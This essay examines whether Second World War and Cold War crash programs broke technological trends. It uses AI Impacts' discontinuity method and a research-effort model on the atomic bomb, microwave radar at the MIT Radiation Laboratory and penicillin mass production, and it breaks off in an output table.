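# Wartime and Cold War crash programs other than the Manhattan Project, and whether they broke technological trends

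## How to tell a broken trend from progress that came early

A crash program is a state-backed effort that concentrates money, people and priority on one technical goal under a deadline. Governments ran many of them between 1940 and 1990. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States put microwave radar and mass-produced penicillin into service, and Germany built a long-range rocket. Cold War programs produced new spy planes, the Moon landing and supersonic airliners, and several countries attempted to develop machine intelligence.

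A crash program may make a technology leap ahead, or it may only finish something that other people would have finished a few years later. The two cases look alike because in both the technology did not exist before the program and did afterwards. A program's success is therefore not enough to prove that concentrated effort makes technology leap ahead, though people who want a government to spend heavily on some new technology often cite it as proof. Telling the two cases apart takes records of progress from before and after the program, and some idea of what would have happened without it.

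### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The first cost estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year, the project accounted for 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of US GDP.

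The Manhattan Project gave the United States an enormous jump in the power of explosives, measured by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* is a study of this jump by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about how artificial intelligence may develop. Chemical explosives had gone from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb of 1945, reached around 4,500, another eleven doublings, which would have taken more than five thousand years at the old pace. Working from the individual data points, AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 if the earlier trend is drawn differently.

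The seven thousand years of progress that came with nuclear weapons probably owed little to the 0.4 percent of GDP spent on them. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributed the size of the jump to physics. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction will not start without a critical mass of material, so the first bomb could hardly have been weak. A world that had spent a little money on the problem for centuries would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then, suddenly, very powerful ones. One reader objected that small nuclear explosions are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett warhead, which had a yield of about ten tons of TNT. Yields can be that small, but the relevant measure is energy per unit of weight, and even small warheads far exceed TNT on that measure. On Grace's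 admittedly speculative account, the money made nuclear weapons arrive sooner.

The jump from conventional to nuclear weapons is not clear when measured by explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. The same explosive energy from one more Fat Man-type bomb cost about $16,800, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946. AI Impacts found no clear gain on this measure, though the evidence is thin and the TNT price covers only the filling of a conventional bomb.

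The Manhattan Project is also a single case, and people remember it because it worked, so anyone who starts from it leaves out less successful programs. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government launched a large effort to develop energy technology. From 1975 to 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, compared with an average of $4 billion a year for the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service notes that most observers regard the energy effort as less successful. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a prominent part of it, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

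### Counting progress in years

Comparing bombs with bridges and telegraph cables requires a common unit. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses years of earlier progress. The researchers pick a measure and collect its record values over time. For each new record, they work out the trend up to the previous record, usually a straight line or an exponential, and its average rate. The discontinuity is the number of years that trend would have needed to get from the previous record to the new one, minus the years that actually passed.

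In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The rise is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, it finds no discontinuity if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives all at once. A crash program that rescues a neglected field can therefore do a great deal without counting as a discontinuity. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the 600 units had been growing by a third of a percent a year, instead of by a flat 2 units, the same jump to 800 would come to about 81 years.

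AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and anything above that large. It calls the discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clean enough for the new point to be a clear departure from it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It reports 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, since one event can break several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

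Few of the ten technological jumps listed in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were crash programs, so technology can evidently jump without one. The list includes the *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel; two Atlantic telegraph cables, for which the businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money after repeated failures; a bridge in New York; a superconducting ceramic; an Egyptian pyramid; and the first non-stop Atlantic flight, for which a newspaper had offered a cash prize. Besides the bomb, only a German long-range cannon of 1918 and the first intercontinental missile came directly from state weapons work.

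These counts don't show how often technology jumps, because the researchers began with about ninety suggestions from people they had asked for examples of abrupt advances, and kept those they could find data for. About a third of the trends had a large, robust discontinuity, a share that AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound for trends in general. Much of the data is also unreliable. Grace expected further checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

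Choosing which curve to fit to past data takes judgement, and the choice can greatly change the result. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight line or an exponential fitted to the sizes of earlier warships. But those sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that.

A threshold metric counts a technology only once it passes a minimum on some other dimension, so it produces jumps almost by construction. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft got faster for the next sixteen years but lacked the range to cross, so they did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic.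 When their range reached some 1,600 miles in 1919, one flight raised that record about fourfold, a discontinuity of 351 years. The airspeed record, which has no minimum range, shows no discontinuity in that year.

Narrow measures also jump more often than broad ones. Grace separated features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from everything else, and found 4.6 discontinuities per trend among the features against 0.7 among the rest. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in what they care about most and usually find many small ones, so those measures improve gradually. A crash program tends to aim at a feature, such as altitude, speed or a man on the Moon, so one should expect its chart to show sharp jumps.

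### What the later years reveal

A jump on the day a program delivers can fit several different histories. Suppose a program caused the rise from 600 to 800 in the example above. The record might then stay at 800 until the old line, climbing 2 units a year, catches up, in which case the program brought forward progress that was coming anyway (early arrival). The measure might instead keep rising at 2 a year from its new height, always 95 years ahead of the old line (a level shift), or start rising faster than before, say at 4 a year (a change of slope). The program might also have produced no break at all, with every point close to the old line.

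| Outcome | Year 5 | Year 55 | Year 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 610 (0 years ahead) | 710 (0) | 810 (0) |
| Early arrival | 800 (95) | 800 (45) | 810 (0) |
| Level shift | 800 (95) | 900 (95) | 1,000 (95) |
| Change of slope | 800 (95) | 1,000 (145) | 1,200 (195) |

The last three rows are identical in year 5 and differ only in later columns, so telling them apart requires seeing whether the lead over the old trend line closes, holds or widens.

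The Egyptian pyramids are an example of progress that came early. Builders raised the height record from 13 meters to 146.5 meters in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Explosives broke their trend. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) gives their power as 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945 and 5 million times by 1960, so their lead over the old trend kept widening for at least fifteen years. A trend can also become steeper without any single large jump. When jet-propelled cars arrived, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles an hour per year to 164, yet no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

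Jumps and changes of slope often come together. Grace counted 15 of 38 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking, and the sample leans towards dramatic trends. If the pattern holds up, a jump is at least weak evidence that more fast progress will follow.

Deciding whether a slope has really changed is a statistical problem. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts starts a new trend only at the third point, after two fast advances in a row. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a blog post about the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, uses a stricter test. It compares a straight line with a bent one, using a score that penalizes the extra parameter, then repeats the comparison a few thousand times, each time with a random fifth of the data deleted. The bent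 line does better. Few historical programs left enough data points for such a test, so judgements about their slopes will usually rest on a handful of records.

Even a good chart answers only part of the question, because extending the old trend doesn't necessarily show what would have happened without the program. By 1939 most physicists thought an atomic bomb plausible, so nobody then should have expected explosives to keep improving at their medieval pace for another seven thousand years. Without the Manhattan Project, a bomb would probably have come some years later, perhaps in another country. Telling a broken trend from early progress also requires knowing how close rivals were and what happened to the field when the money stopped.

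### How many years extra effort can buy

Economists have a standard way of relating research effort to progress, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of a technology, R is the research effort and δ is a constant. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated work, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ at 0.5, four times the effort yields only twice the speed.

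Solving the equation gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (the running total of R^λ)

so the level of technology depends on the running total of R^λ and on nothing else that changes over time. That makes the effect of a burst easy to find. Let normal effort be 1, so that each ordinary year adds 1 to the total. A program that multiplies effort by m for T years adds T × m^λ. Normal effort would have needed T × m^λ years to add as much, and only T years have gone by. Progress therefore arrives

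T(m^λ − 1) years early.

This is the same subtraction that gave the 95 years. The difficulty of finding new ideas, β, cancels out because it would have slowed the ordinary path at exactly the same points.

If a program multiplies effort by ten for four years and λ is 0.5, it progresses about 3.16 times as fast as usual, since 3.16 is roughly the square root of 10. It does about 12.6 years of ordinary work in 4, so progress comes about 8.6 years early. The table shows this lead, in years, for other four-year programs.

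| λ | 3 times the effort | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 122 |
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 396 |

The exponent λ matters at least as much as the budget. A program that raises the budget a hundredfold in a field where λ is 0.2 gains less than one that raises it tenfold where λ is 0.5.

Economists do not know λ well. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and got an average of about 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. The estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) run from 0.10 to 0.85. Recent models of AI progress tend to assume values above the average. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses 0.5, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. An exponent of 0.5 is a reasonable middle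 value, but the true one could easily be less than half that.

The multiplier m is nearly as hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that measured effort in a young field depends heavily on whether one counts only the people on the leading projects or everyone whose work feeds into them. The same crash program may multiply effort a hundredfold by the narrow count and less than double it by the broad one. Spending is a poor measure too, because a sudden increase bids up the price of scarce people and equipment. Erdil and colleagues also warn that often no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

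The formula is rough, but it can rule out some explanations. For effort alone to produce a 7,000-year jump in four years, with λ at 0.5, the Manhattan Project would have had to multiply research on explosives about three million times. The project spent around $440 million a year, so the whole world would have been spending about $140 a year before it. With λ at 1, the multiplier falls to about 1,750, which implies a less implausible $250,000 a year. But a λ of 1 means no duplicated work, and the project paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once. Most of the jump must have come from something other than spending, which fits Grace's argument about physics.

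The formula gives the lead on the day a program ends. If effort then returns to its old level and stays there, the lead never closes, and the result is a level shift. If researchers leave when the funding does, effort falls below what it would have been and the old trend catches up. The lead also shrinks if normal effort was growing anyway, because more work is done each year and the program's head start amounts to fewer years of it. With normal effort growing 10 percent a year and λ at 0.5, a program worth 8.6 years of work at the rate prevailing when it ends has a lead of about 7 years at its end, 4 years fifteen years later, and 2 years thirty years after its end.

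A lasting change of slope is harder to get. In a field whose normal effort was flat, a government can do it by keeping the program's higher budget permanently. In a growing field, even a permanent tenfold increase in effort ends up producing a fixed lead, about 24 years if normal effort grows 10 percent a year. A technology can also change the slope by speeding up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this feeds on itself only if, with the number of researchers fixed, a 1 percent rise in the level of the technology raises the pace of discovery by more than 1 percent. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the pace rises by well below 1 percent. The paper also describes "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls, either because a component that nobody has improved becomes the bottleneck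 or because the improved one nears its ceiling. For example, software that already uses its hardware at 50 percent efficiency can at most double in speed. A steep slope in the first ten years after a program may be one of these spurts.

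## Microwave radar and the MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940 to 1945

Radar finds distant objects by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. By 1940 Britain, Germany and the United States all had working sets, most of which used wavelengths of a meter or more. The wartime crash program moved radar to wavelengths of about 10 centimeters, called microwaves. Two physicists at a British university invented the tube that made this possible, the cavity magnetron. The MIT Radiation Laboratory, which grew to nearly 4,000 people, then built radar sets around it. Because the invention and the large program happened in different places, their contributions are easier to separate than those behind the atomic bomb.

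### Why radar needed short waves

A radio beam spreads as it leaves the antenna, and its width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 10 centimeters, a dish 1.75 meters across gives a beam 4 degrees wide. At 1.5 meters, a common wavelength for airborne sets in 1940, the same beam would need a dish 26 meters across, which is longer than a Lancaster bomber.

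Aircraft therefore carried small antennas with very broad beams, and the ground below returned a strong echo. According to *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013), that echo hid any target farther away than the aircraft's height above the ground. A night fighter at 3,000 meters could not detect a bomber 4 kilometers ahead. Ground stations could use larger antennas, and Britain's Chain Home early-warning stations had masts 100 meters tall (Science Museum Group, *Original cavity magnetron*).

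A narrow beam also reaches farther, because it concentrates its energy on the target. For a given target and receiver, the maximum range R obeys

R⁴ ∝ P A² / L²

where P is the power of the transmitter, A the area of the antenna and L the wavelength. With the same antenna, going from 1.5 meters to 10 centimeters does as much for the range as 225 times the power, and nearly quadruples it. The real gain was smaller, since early microwave receivers were less sensitive. The fourth power also means that transmitter power buys range slowly: a thousandfold increase gives only 5.6 times the range.

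Shorter waves also let a ship's radar detect a surfaced submarine from much farther away. Near the surface of the sea, radar waves that travel straight to a target and those that bounce off the water cancel each other out, but shorter waves extend the radar's coverage closer to the water. The National Defense Research Committee, which organized American weapons research from 1940, also pointed out in its 1946 report on radar that narrow beams are harder to jam.

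Engineers lacked a strong enough transmitter for microwave radar. British researchers estimated that they needed at least 1 kilowatt at about 10 centimeters. With much less power, an air force could not use the advantages of short waves. Ordinary radio tubes fail at such wavelengths because the voltage reverses before the electrons have crossed from one electrode to the other. In the summer of 1940, the National Defense Research Committee asked Alfred Loomis, a rich American with a private laboratory, to look into microwaves. Loomis and a small group found no tube strong enough for practical radar.

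### The cavity magnetron

A magnetron has a heated rod, the cathode, down the middle of a hollow copper cylinder. A high voltage pulls electrons outward from the rod, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle it in a cloud instead of flying straight to the copper. In the cavity version, the copper has several round holes drilled parallel to the rod, each opening onto the central space through a narrow slot. Electrons sweeping past the slots make currents oscillate around the holes, much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle makes a note. The size of the holes sets the wavelength. The oscillating field gathers the cloud into rotating spokes, which pass each slot in step with the oscillation and keep feeding energy into it. A loop of wire in one of the holes carries the microwaves out. This design avoids the problem that had limited ordinary tubes, whose electrons had to cross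 a gap within a single swing of the voltage.

John Randall and Harry Boot built their magnetron at the University of Birmingham, in a group working on radar under contract to the British navy. They sealed it with wax, left it attached to a vacuum pump, and first switched it on on 21 February 1940. Burman (2012) describes them burning out larger and larger car headlamp bulbs as they tried to measure its power. The next day they measured 400 watts at 9.8 centimeters. *The development of E1189 magnetron* says this was about ten times what the group's other microwave tubes could produce, and credits the copper block, which was also the tube's outer wall, so heat escaped easily.

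Four hundred watts was still less than half of what airborne radar needed, and a wax-sealed tube attached to a pump could not be used in an aircraft. The General Electric Company, a British firm unrelated to the American one, took over the design in April. Its engineer Eric Megaw sealed the tube properly and ran it in short pulses. Megaw's tubes wore out quickly at high power until he adopted a thicker, oxide-coated cathode that the engineer Henri Gutton had been using in France. In a running magnetron, some electrons fall back and strike the cathode, and an oxide coating releases many more when they do. Gutton's superior, Maurice Ponte, brought two sample tubes to London on 6 May 1940, days before the German breakthrough. With an oxide cathode, Megaw's magnetron reached 15 kilowatts that summer.

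Blanchard and colleagues give enough figures to set the British tubes beside others of the time.

| Date | Where | Wavelength | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936–37 | Leningrad | 9 cm | 300 W |
| April 1939 | Japan | 10 cm | 500 W |
| Late 1939 | France | 16 cm | 1 kW in pulses |
| February 1940 | Birmingham | 9.8 cm | 400 W, continuous |
| Summer 1940 | General Electric Company | 10 cm | 10–15 kW in pulses |
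| September 1940 | General Electric Company | 10 cm | 100 kW in pulses |
| May 1941 | Birmingham | 10 cm | 1 MW in pulses |

A Japanese tube had produced more power than the famous Birmingham tube at the same wavelength ten months earlier, though nobody in Britain knew about it. Tube power then climbed steeply, from 500 watts in April 1939 to a megawatt in May 1941, a two thousandfold increase in about two years.

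Whether that broke the trend depends on which tubes define it. Power rose by two-thirds in about two years between the Leningrad and Japanese tubes. At that rate a two-thousandfold increase would take nearly 30 years, which puts the British about 28 years ahead of the trend. Gutton's tubes went from 10 watts in 1938 to 1 kilowatt at the end of 1939, and at that rate a megawatt would have come only about ten months later than the British reached it. Each trend rests on a couple of tubes, so neither result is robust in AI Impacts' sense.

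The later figures also overstate the improvement because they give peak power during pulses. A radar that sends a thousand pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second, transmits for only a thousandth of the time. At a peak of 1 megawatt its average power is 1 kilowatt, two and a half times what Randall and Boot got on their second day. Radar needed strong, short pulses, but much of the thousandfold gain came from concentrating a similar average power into them.

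### From one tube to a laboratory

Britain now had the magnetron but not enough factories. After France fell, Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, proposed sharing Britain's technical secrets with the Americans so that American industry could use them. Winston Churchill approved the plan on 9 August 1940, and the Tizard Mission brought a 10-kilowatt magnetron to the United States in early September. A contemporary historian, quoted in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". The mission also asked for a radar set that would let a night fighter find a bomber. Its members had calculated that the magnetron could do this at 3 or 4 miles.

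Loomis's committee decided to follow the British example and put physicists in a special laboratory. It chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose president worried about the effect on the campus but gave in. The committee named the laboratory the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think its staff worked on nuclear physics, which in 1940 seemed too immature to matter in the war. The National Defense Research Committee funded the laboratory, and later its parent body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, did.

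Work started in November 1940 with 20 to 30 people. The committee had already ordered the main components from industrial firms, and by the end of the year the physicists had a crude microwave radar working on an MIT roof. In February 1941 a set meant for aircraft tracked a small plane more than 2 miles away. By March the set was in a bomber and had a range of 6 miles. The staff were by then planning what the National Defense Research Committee's report calls their first "crash" program, fifteen hand-built sets for a new night fighter.

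Some of the founders had expected to finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and go home. Instead the staff grew to nearly 500 by the end of 1941, 1,700 a year later and 2,700 at the end of 1943. The encyclopedia article *MIT Radiation Laboratory* gives 3,897 for August 1945. None of the laboratory's radar sets was in combat at the end of 1941, but by June 1943 the American forces had received nearly 6,000 sets of its design and ordered 22,000 more.

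The founders had also expected to hand working models to manufacturers, who would do the rest, but very few companies could. A new radar set needed new tubes, insulating materials, metalwork and test equipment that no one made in quantity. The laboratory's staff ended up dealing with hundreds of firms. They opened an office to find factories with spare capacity, trained the firms' engineers at MIT, and sent their own people to help design the production lines. A car maker built precision antenna mounts, and a lock maker produced the metal pipes that carry microwaves. The radio company Philco brought one laboratory set to full production in nine months, which the committee's report presents as a model case.

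Military officers also had to work differently. The physicists asked them to describe how they fought and what went wrong, instead of specifying the size and weight of the set they wanted. The laboratory would then suggest equipment, and sometimes new tactics. The National Defense Research Committee's report credits many of the most spectacular successes to this approach. The people who ran the program wrote that report, so its account may be somewhat flattering.

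The research cost little compared with the production it led to. *MIT Radiation Laboratory* puts the laboratory's contracts at $106.8 million, about a twentieth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Spending reached nearly $4 million a month in 1945, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later research center at the same university, and the Radiation Laboratory's designs led to $1.5 billion of production. That is about $14 of equipment for every dollar of research. Most of the money came late. The whole government radar research program had spent only $28 million by April 1943. According to the committee's report, the ideas already in hand by then were enough to occupy the entire staff. For the rest of the war, the work was mainly engineering, production and helping soldiers and sailors use the sets.

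According to MIT News, the laboratory designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war. Gross and Sampat put American purchases at more than $3 billion, so the laboratory's $1.5 billion is about half of the American total. Its share of all the radar that the Allies and their enemies used must have been smaller. The laboratory also did not do all the work on its own designs. Bell Telephone Laboratories took over the night-fighter set in 1941 and developed it into the version that American and British crews flew.

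### A gun radar and a submarine hunter

Anti-aircraft gunners have to aim where a plane will be when the shell arrives, so they need its position continuously and precisely. Older radars had beams too wide for this, and gunners relied on searchlights or optical sights for the final aim. The SCR-584, which began as one of the laboratory's first three projects, had a beam 4 degrees wide but could follow a plane to within about a tenth of a degree.

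It did this with conical scanning, which Loomis had proposed in 1940. The antenna points its beam slightly off the dish's axis and spins it around that axis, so the beam traces a narrow cone. The echo stays equally strong throughout each turn if the plane is on the axis, but grows and fades once per turn if the plane is off to one side. The timing of the peak gives the direction of the error, and the size of the variation gives the amount. Motors turn the dish until the variation disappears, and a computer uses the dish's angles and the distance to the plane to point the guns.

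An experimental version of the SCR-584 radar tracked aircraft automatically from an MIT roof in March 1941, after a few months of work. A version in a truck was ready for trials by the end of the year, and the factory model was essentially a copy of it. According to the American Physical Society's page *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, the SCR-584 first saw battle more than two years later, in 1944 at Anzio, Italy, where German forces had learned to jam its predecessor and were unprepared for microwaves.

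The sea-search radar went into service much faster. Test crews flying the night-fighter set over water noticed that it was very good at finding ships. When German submarines began sinking ships off the American coast in early 1942, the laboratory rebuilt parts meant for night fighters and fitted them to ten bombers, which soon found and sank submarines. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history, such radars turned the tide. It reports that submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943 combined, while aircraft with the radar destroyed 25 submarines in those two months. The timing fits that claim, but the Allies also gained escort carriers, longer-range aircraft and better codebreaking that year, so the figures cannot show how much of the change came from radar.

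Some projects were slow regardless of effort. The staff did not start on a long-range microwave set for early warning until 1942, partly because early magnetrons were too weak and partly because a prewar Army design with a longer wavelength already met the need. The microwave set took nearly two years to develop. Factories began producing it only shortly before the war ended, and the forces in Europe had only five, all built by the laboratory itself. For distant warning, where a huge ground antenna was acceptable, longer-wave radar remained adequate until the end of the war.

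### Who else was close

Engineers in several countries had the main idea of the cavity magnetron before Randall and Boot. An engineer at Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on a version in 1934, and engineers working for the German firm Telefunken did so in 1935 and 1938. Companies around the world filed about 2,000 magnetron patents between 1920 and 1945.

In Leningrad, N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov built a four-cavity tube that gave 300 watts in 1936–37, but they could not get more power from it without burning out the cathode. Gutton solved the cathode problem in France, in a tube with a different kind of anode. In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima's eight-cavity tube gave 500 watts in April 1939. When Nakajima saw the British tube in a London museum in 1953, he found it hard at first to tell it from the Japanese one.

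Randall and Boot knew nothing of the Soviet or Japanese tubes, and the Japanese worked in military secrecy. When Ponte brought the French cathode to London, the British did not tell their ally about the cavities. A German report from May 1943 shows that Telefunken's engineers already understood the principle from the Leningrad work. The report's discovery in 2001 led Bernard Lovell, who had worked on British wartime radar, to ask whether the secrecy had been necessary. Without Randall and Boot's work at Birmingham, somebody else would very probably have built a powerful 10-centimeter magnetron within a few years, and might have done so sooner if the teams had been able to talk to each other.

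People had tried magnetrons in radar since 1933, when a German engineer used a Dutch tube in trials for a naval set. An American at an Army laboratory detected ships entering New York harbor with a 9-centimeter tube in 1934, and the French fitted an obstacle detector to the liner *Normandie* in 1935. Blanchard and colleagues note that the German, American and Dutch trials led to nothing further. The tubes were weak and no military service was pressing for results.

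Britain began developing microwave radar independently of the American laboratory. Its first set detected an aircraft in mid-August 1940, before the Tizard Mission reached America, and flight trials began in March 1941, the same month the MIT team installed its set in a bomber. The two countries shared nearly everything afterwards, and the National Defense Research Committee's report says that hardly an idea arose on either side of the Atlantic without some contribution from the other. Britain would have had microwave radar without the American laboratory, though probably fewer sets of fewer kinds.

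Germany is the better test of what a large, coordinated effort added, since German engineers had good radar before the war and knew about cavity magnetrons. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that the Allies were soon two or three years ahead of Germany in radar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) attributes this gap to Germany having too many competing agencies that did not communicate well. It also says that American research lagged behind Britain's and Germany's between the wars, partly because it had no central direction, and that the new wartime agencies and the Radiation Laboratory greatly boosted it.

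A larger research effort, as well as better organization, could explain the Allied lead. Suppose that the Allies gained two and a half years on Germany in the three years after the laboratory opened, which means they progressed about 1.8 times as fast. By the formula for research effort in the previous section, a little over three times the German effort would be enough if λ is 0.5, but it would take about twenty times if λ is 0.2, the average of published estimates. A threefold advantage is easy to believe, since Britain and the United States pooled their physicists and had American industry behind them, and it would explain the lead without special credit for central direction. If the Allies needed a twentyfold advantage, organization must have mattered a good deal. Nobody has measured the two efforts well enough to tell which is right.

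### When the money stopped

The laboratory closed on 31 December 1945. The government dismantled it in five months, after five years of building it up, and most of the staff returned to universities. Before leaving, they wrote up what they knew in some twenty-seven volumes, which McGraw-Hill sold to the public. The knowledge therefore outlasted the project, and a rival company or country could start from the wartime level without repeating the work.

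Industry kept some of the gains too. Raytheon, which had made tubes before the war, worked out how to mass-produce magnetrons and made more than 80 percent of those the Allies used, according to Route 128 History's *1940 to 1960*, a local history of the Boston technology belt. The company also began making complete radar sets during the war. The laboratory's staff had taught many other firms to make microwave parts. Magnetrons later went into microwave ovens, and the laboratory's aid for landing aircraft in bad weather stayed in use in peacetime.

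Funding for microwave radar never really fell back to its prewar level. In 1952, MIT opened Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defense against the Soviet Union, with many of the Radiation Laboratory's people and much of its way of running projects. *Radar Development at Lincoln Laboratory* (Delaney and Ward, 2000) traces the new laboratory's later work on missile defense and satellite tracking back to the wartime research. Only six years separated the two laboratories, and plentiful Cold War funding followed, so it is hard to say whether microwave radar would have stayed ahead of its prewar path without another government program.

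## Penicillin mass production, 1941 to 1945

Certain molds make penicillin, which kills many of the bacteria that cause blood poisoning, gonorrhea and infected wounds. Like the cavity magnetron, it came to the United States from a British university because British industry had no capacity to spare. The American government began organizing its production in 1941, and by mid-1945 American factories were making enough for about 650,000 patients a month. Private companies paid for most of the plants.

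### From a mold to a medicine

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St. Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mold had killed the bacteria around it on a culture dish. The active substance broke down easily, and neither Fleming nor others who tried could purify it. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017), interest revived after the first sulfa drugs, a product of German research in the 1930s, showed that a chemical could cure bacterial infections.

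Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying penicillin at Oxford in 1939. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract it by moving it from cold, acidic water into a solvent and then into slightly alkaline water, which left many impurities behind. Freeze-drying then produced a stable powder. On 25 May 1940 Florey injected eight mice with deadly bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

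A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse and needs far more penicillin, so the Oxford team turned its laboratory into a small factory, growing the mold in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe face infection, who improved within a day. The team recovered penicillin from his urine to use again, but the supply ran out and he died in March.

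That summer Florey and Heatley flew to the United States and went to an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose staff knew how to grow molds in bulk. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*, the laboratory began work the day after the two men arrived. Florey also won the support of the head of the Committee on Medical Research, the medical branch of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The committee pressed several drug companies to take part, but they hesitated. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* dates the turning point to a meeting ten days after Pearl Harbor, when the companies heard how far the Peoria laboratory had raised the penicillin yield.

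### Better broth, better molds and deeper tanks

Most of that gain came from corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, which the Peoria laboratory tried in nearly everything it fermented. Adding it to the broth raised the penicillin yield tenfold.

The Oxford method had another limit. The mold grew only as a mat on the surface of a shallow liquid, so doubling the output meant doubling the number of trays. In a deep tank, with air bubbling through and a stirrer turning, mold can grow throughout the liquid. Fleming's strain did badly in tanks, however. It gave only 3 or 4 units per milliliter, against about 20 on the surface. (The unit was a tiny amount that the Oxford team defined by its effect on bacteria, and treating one patient took about a million.)

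Peoria's mold experts found a strain that could grow in tanks, then searched the world for better ones. The best came from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market in 1943. *Genomic mutational analysis of the impact of the classical strain improvement program* reports that a natural variant of it made almost three times as much penicillin as the first tank strain. Other laboratories then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants. The best of these gave up to 0.55 milligrams (roughly 1,000 units) per milliliter, about fifty times the early yield from surface cultures.

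The drug companies had to make the tanks work at full size. Bubbling air made the corn liquor foam until Squibb found an additive that stopped it, and purification could lose two-thirds of the product. John L. Smith of Pfizer called the mold "as temperamental as an opera singer". Pfizer had an advantage because it had made citric acid by deep fermentation since 1923 (Swann 1983, *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*). Its first large tank started in August 1943 and was soon making half the company's penicillin. Pfizer then spent five months fitting fourteen bigger tanks into an old ice factory in Brooklyn, and the new plant opened on 1 March 1944. By June the company was making 70 billion units a month, about 60 percent of the American total.

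The government gave penicillin production high priority but relatively little money. The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, took charge of expanding production in 1943. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them first claim on building supplies. The government built six plants for $7.6 million, and companies built sixteen more for $22.6 million, with fast tax write-offs on much of that. Together the plants cost about $30 million, less than a third of the value of the Radiation Laboratory's contracts. The government also collected results from more than 10,000 patients and arranged for competitors to share information without breaking antitrust law.

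### Output and price

Gross and Sampat give monthly output for 1942, June 1944 and June 1945. The other two rows are averages calculated from totals for longer periods.

| Period | US output per month, in units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| First half of 1943 | 130 million | 130 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | 650,000 |
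| 1949 | 11,000 billion | 11 million |

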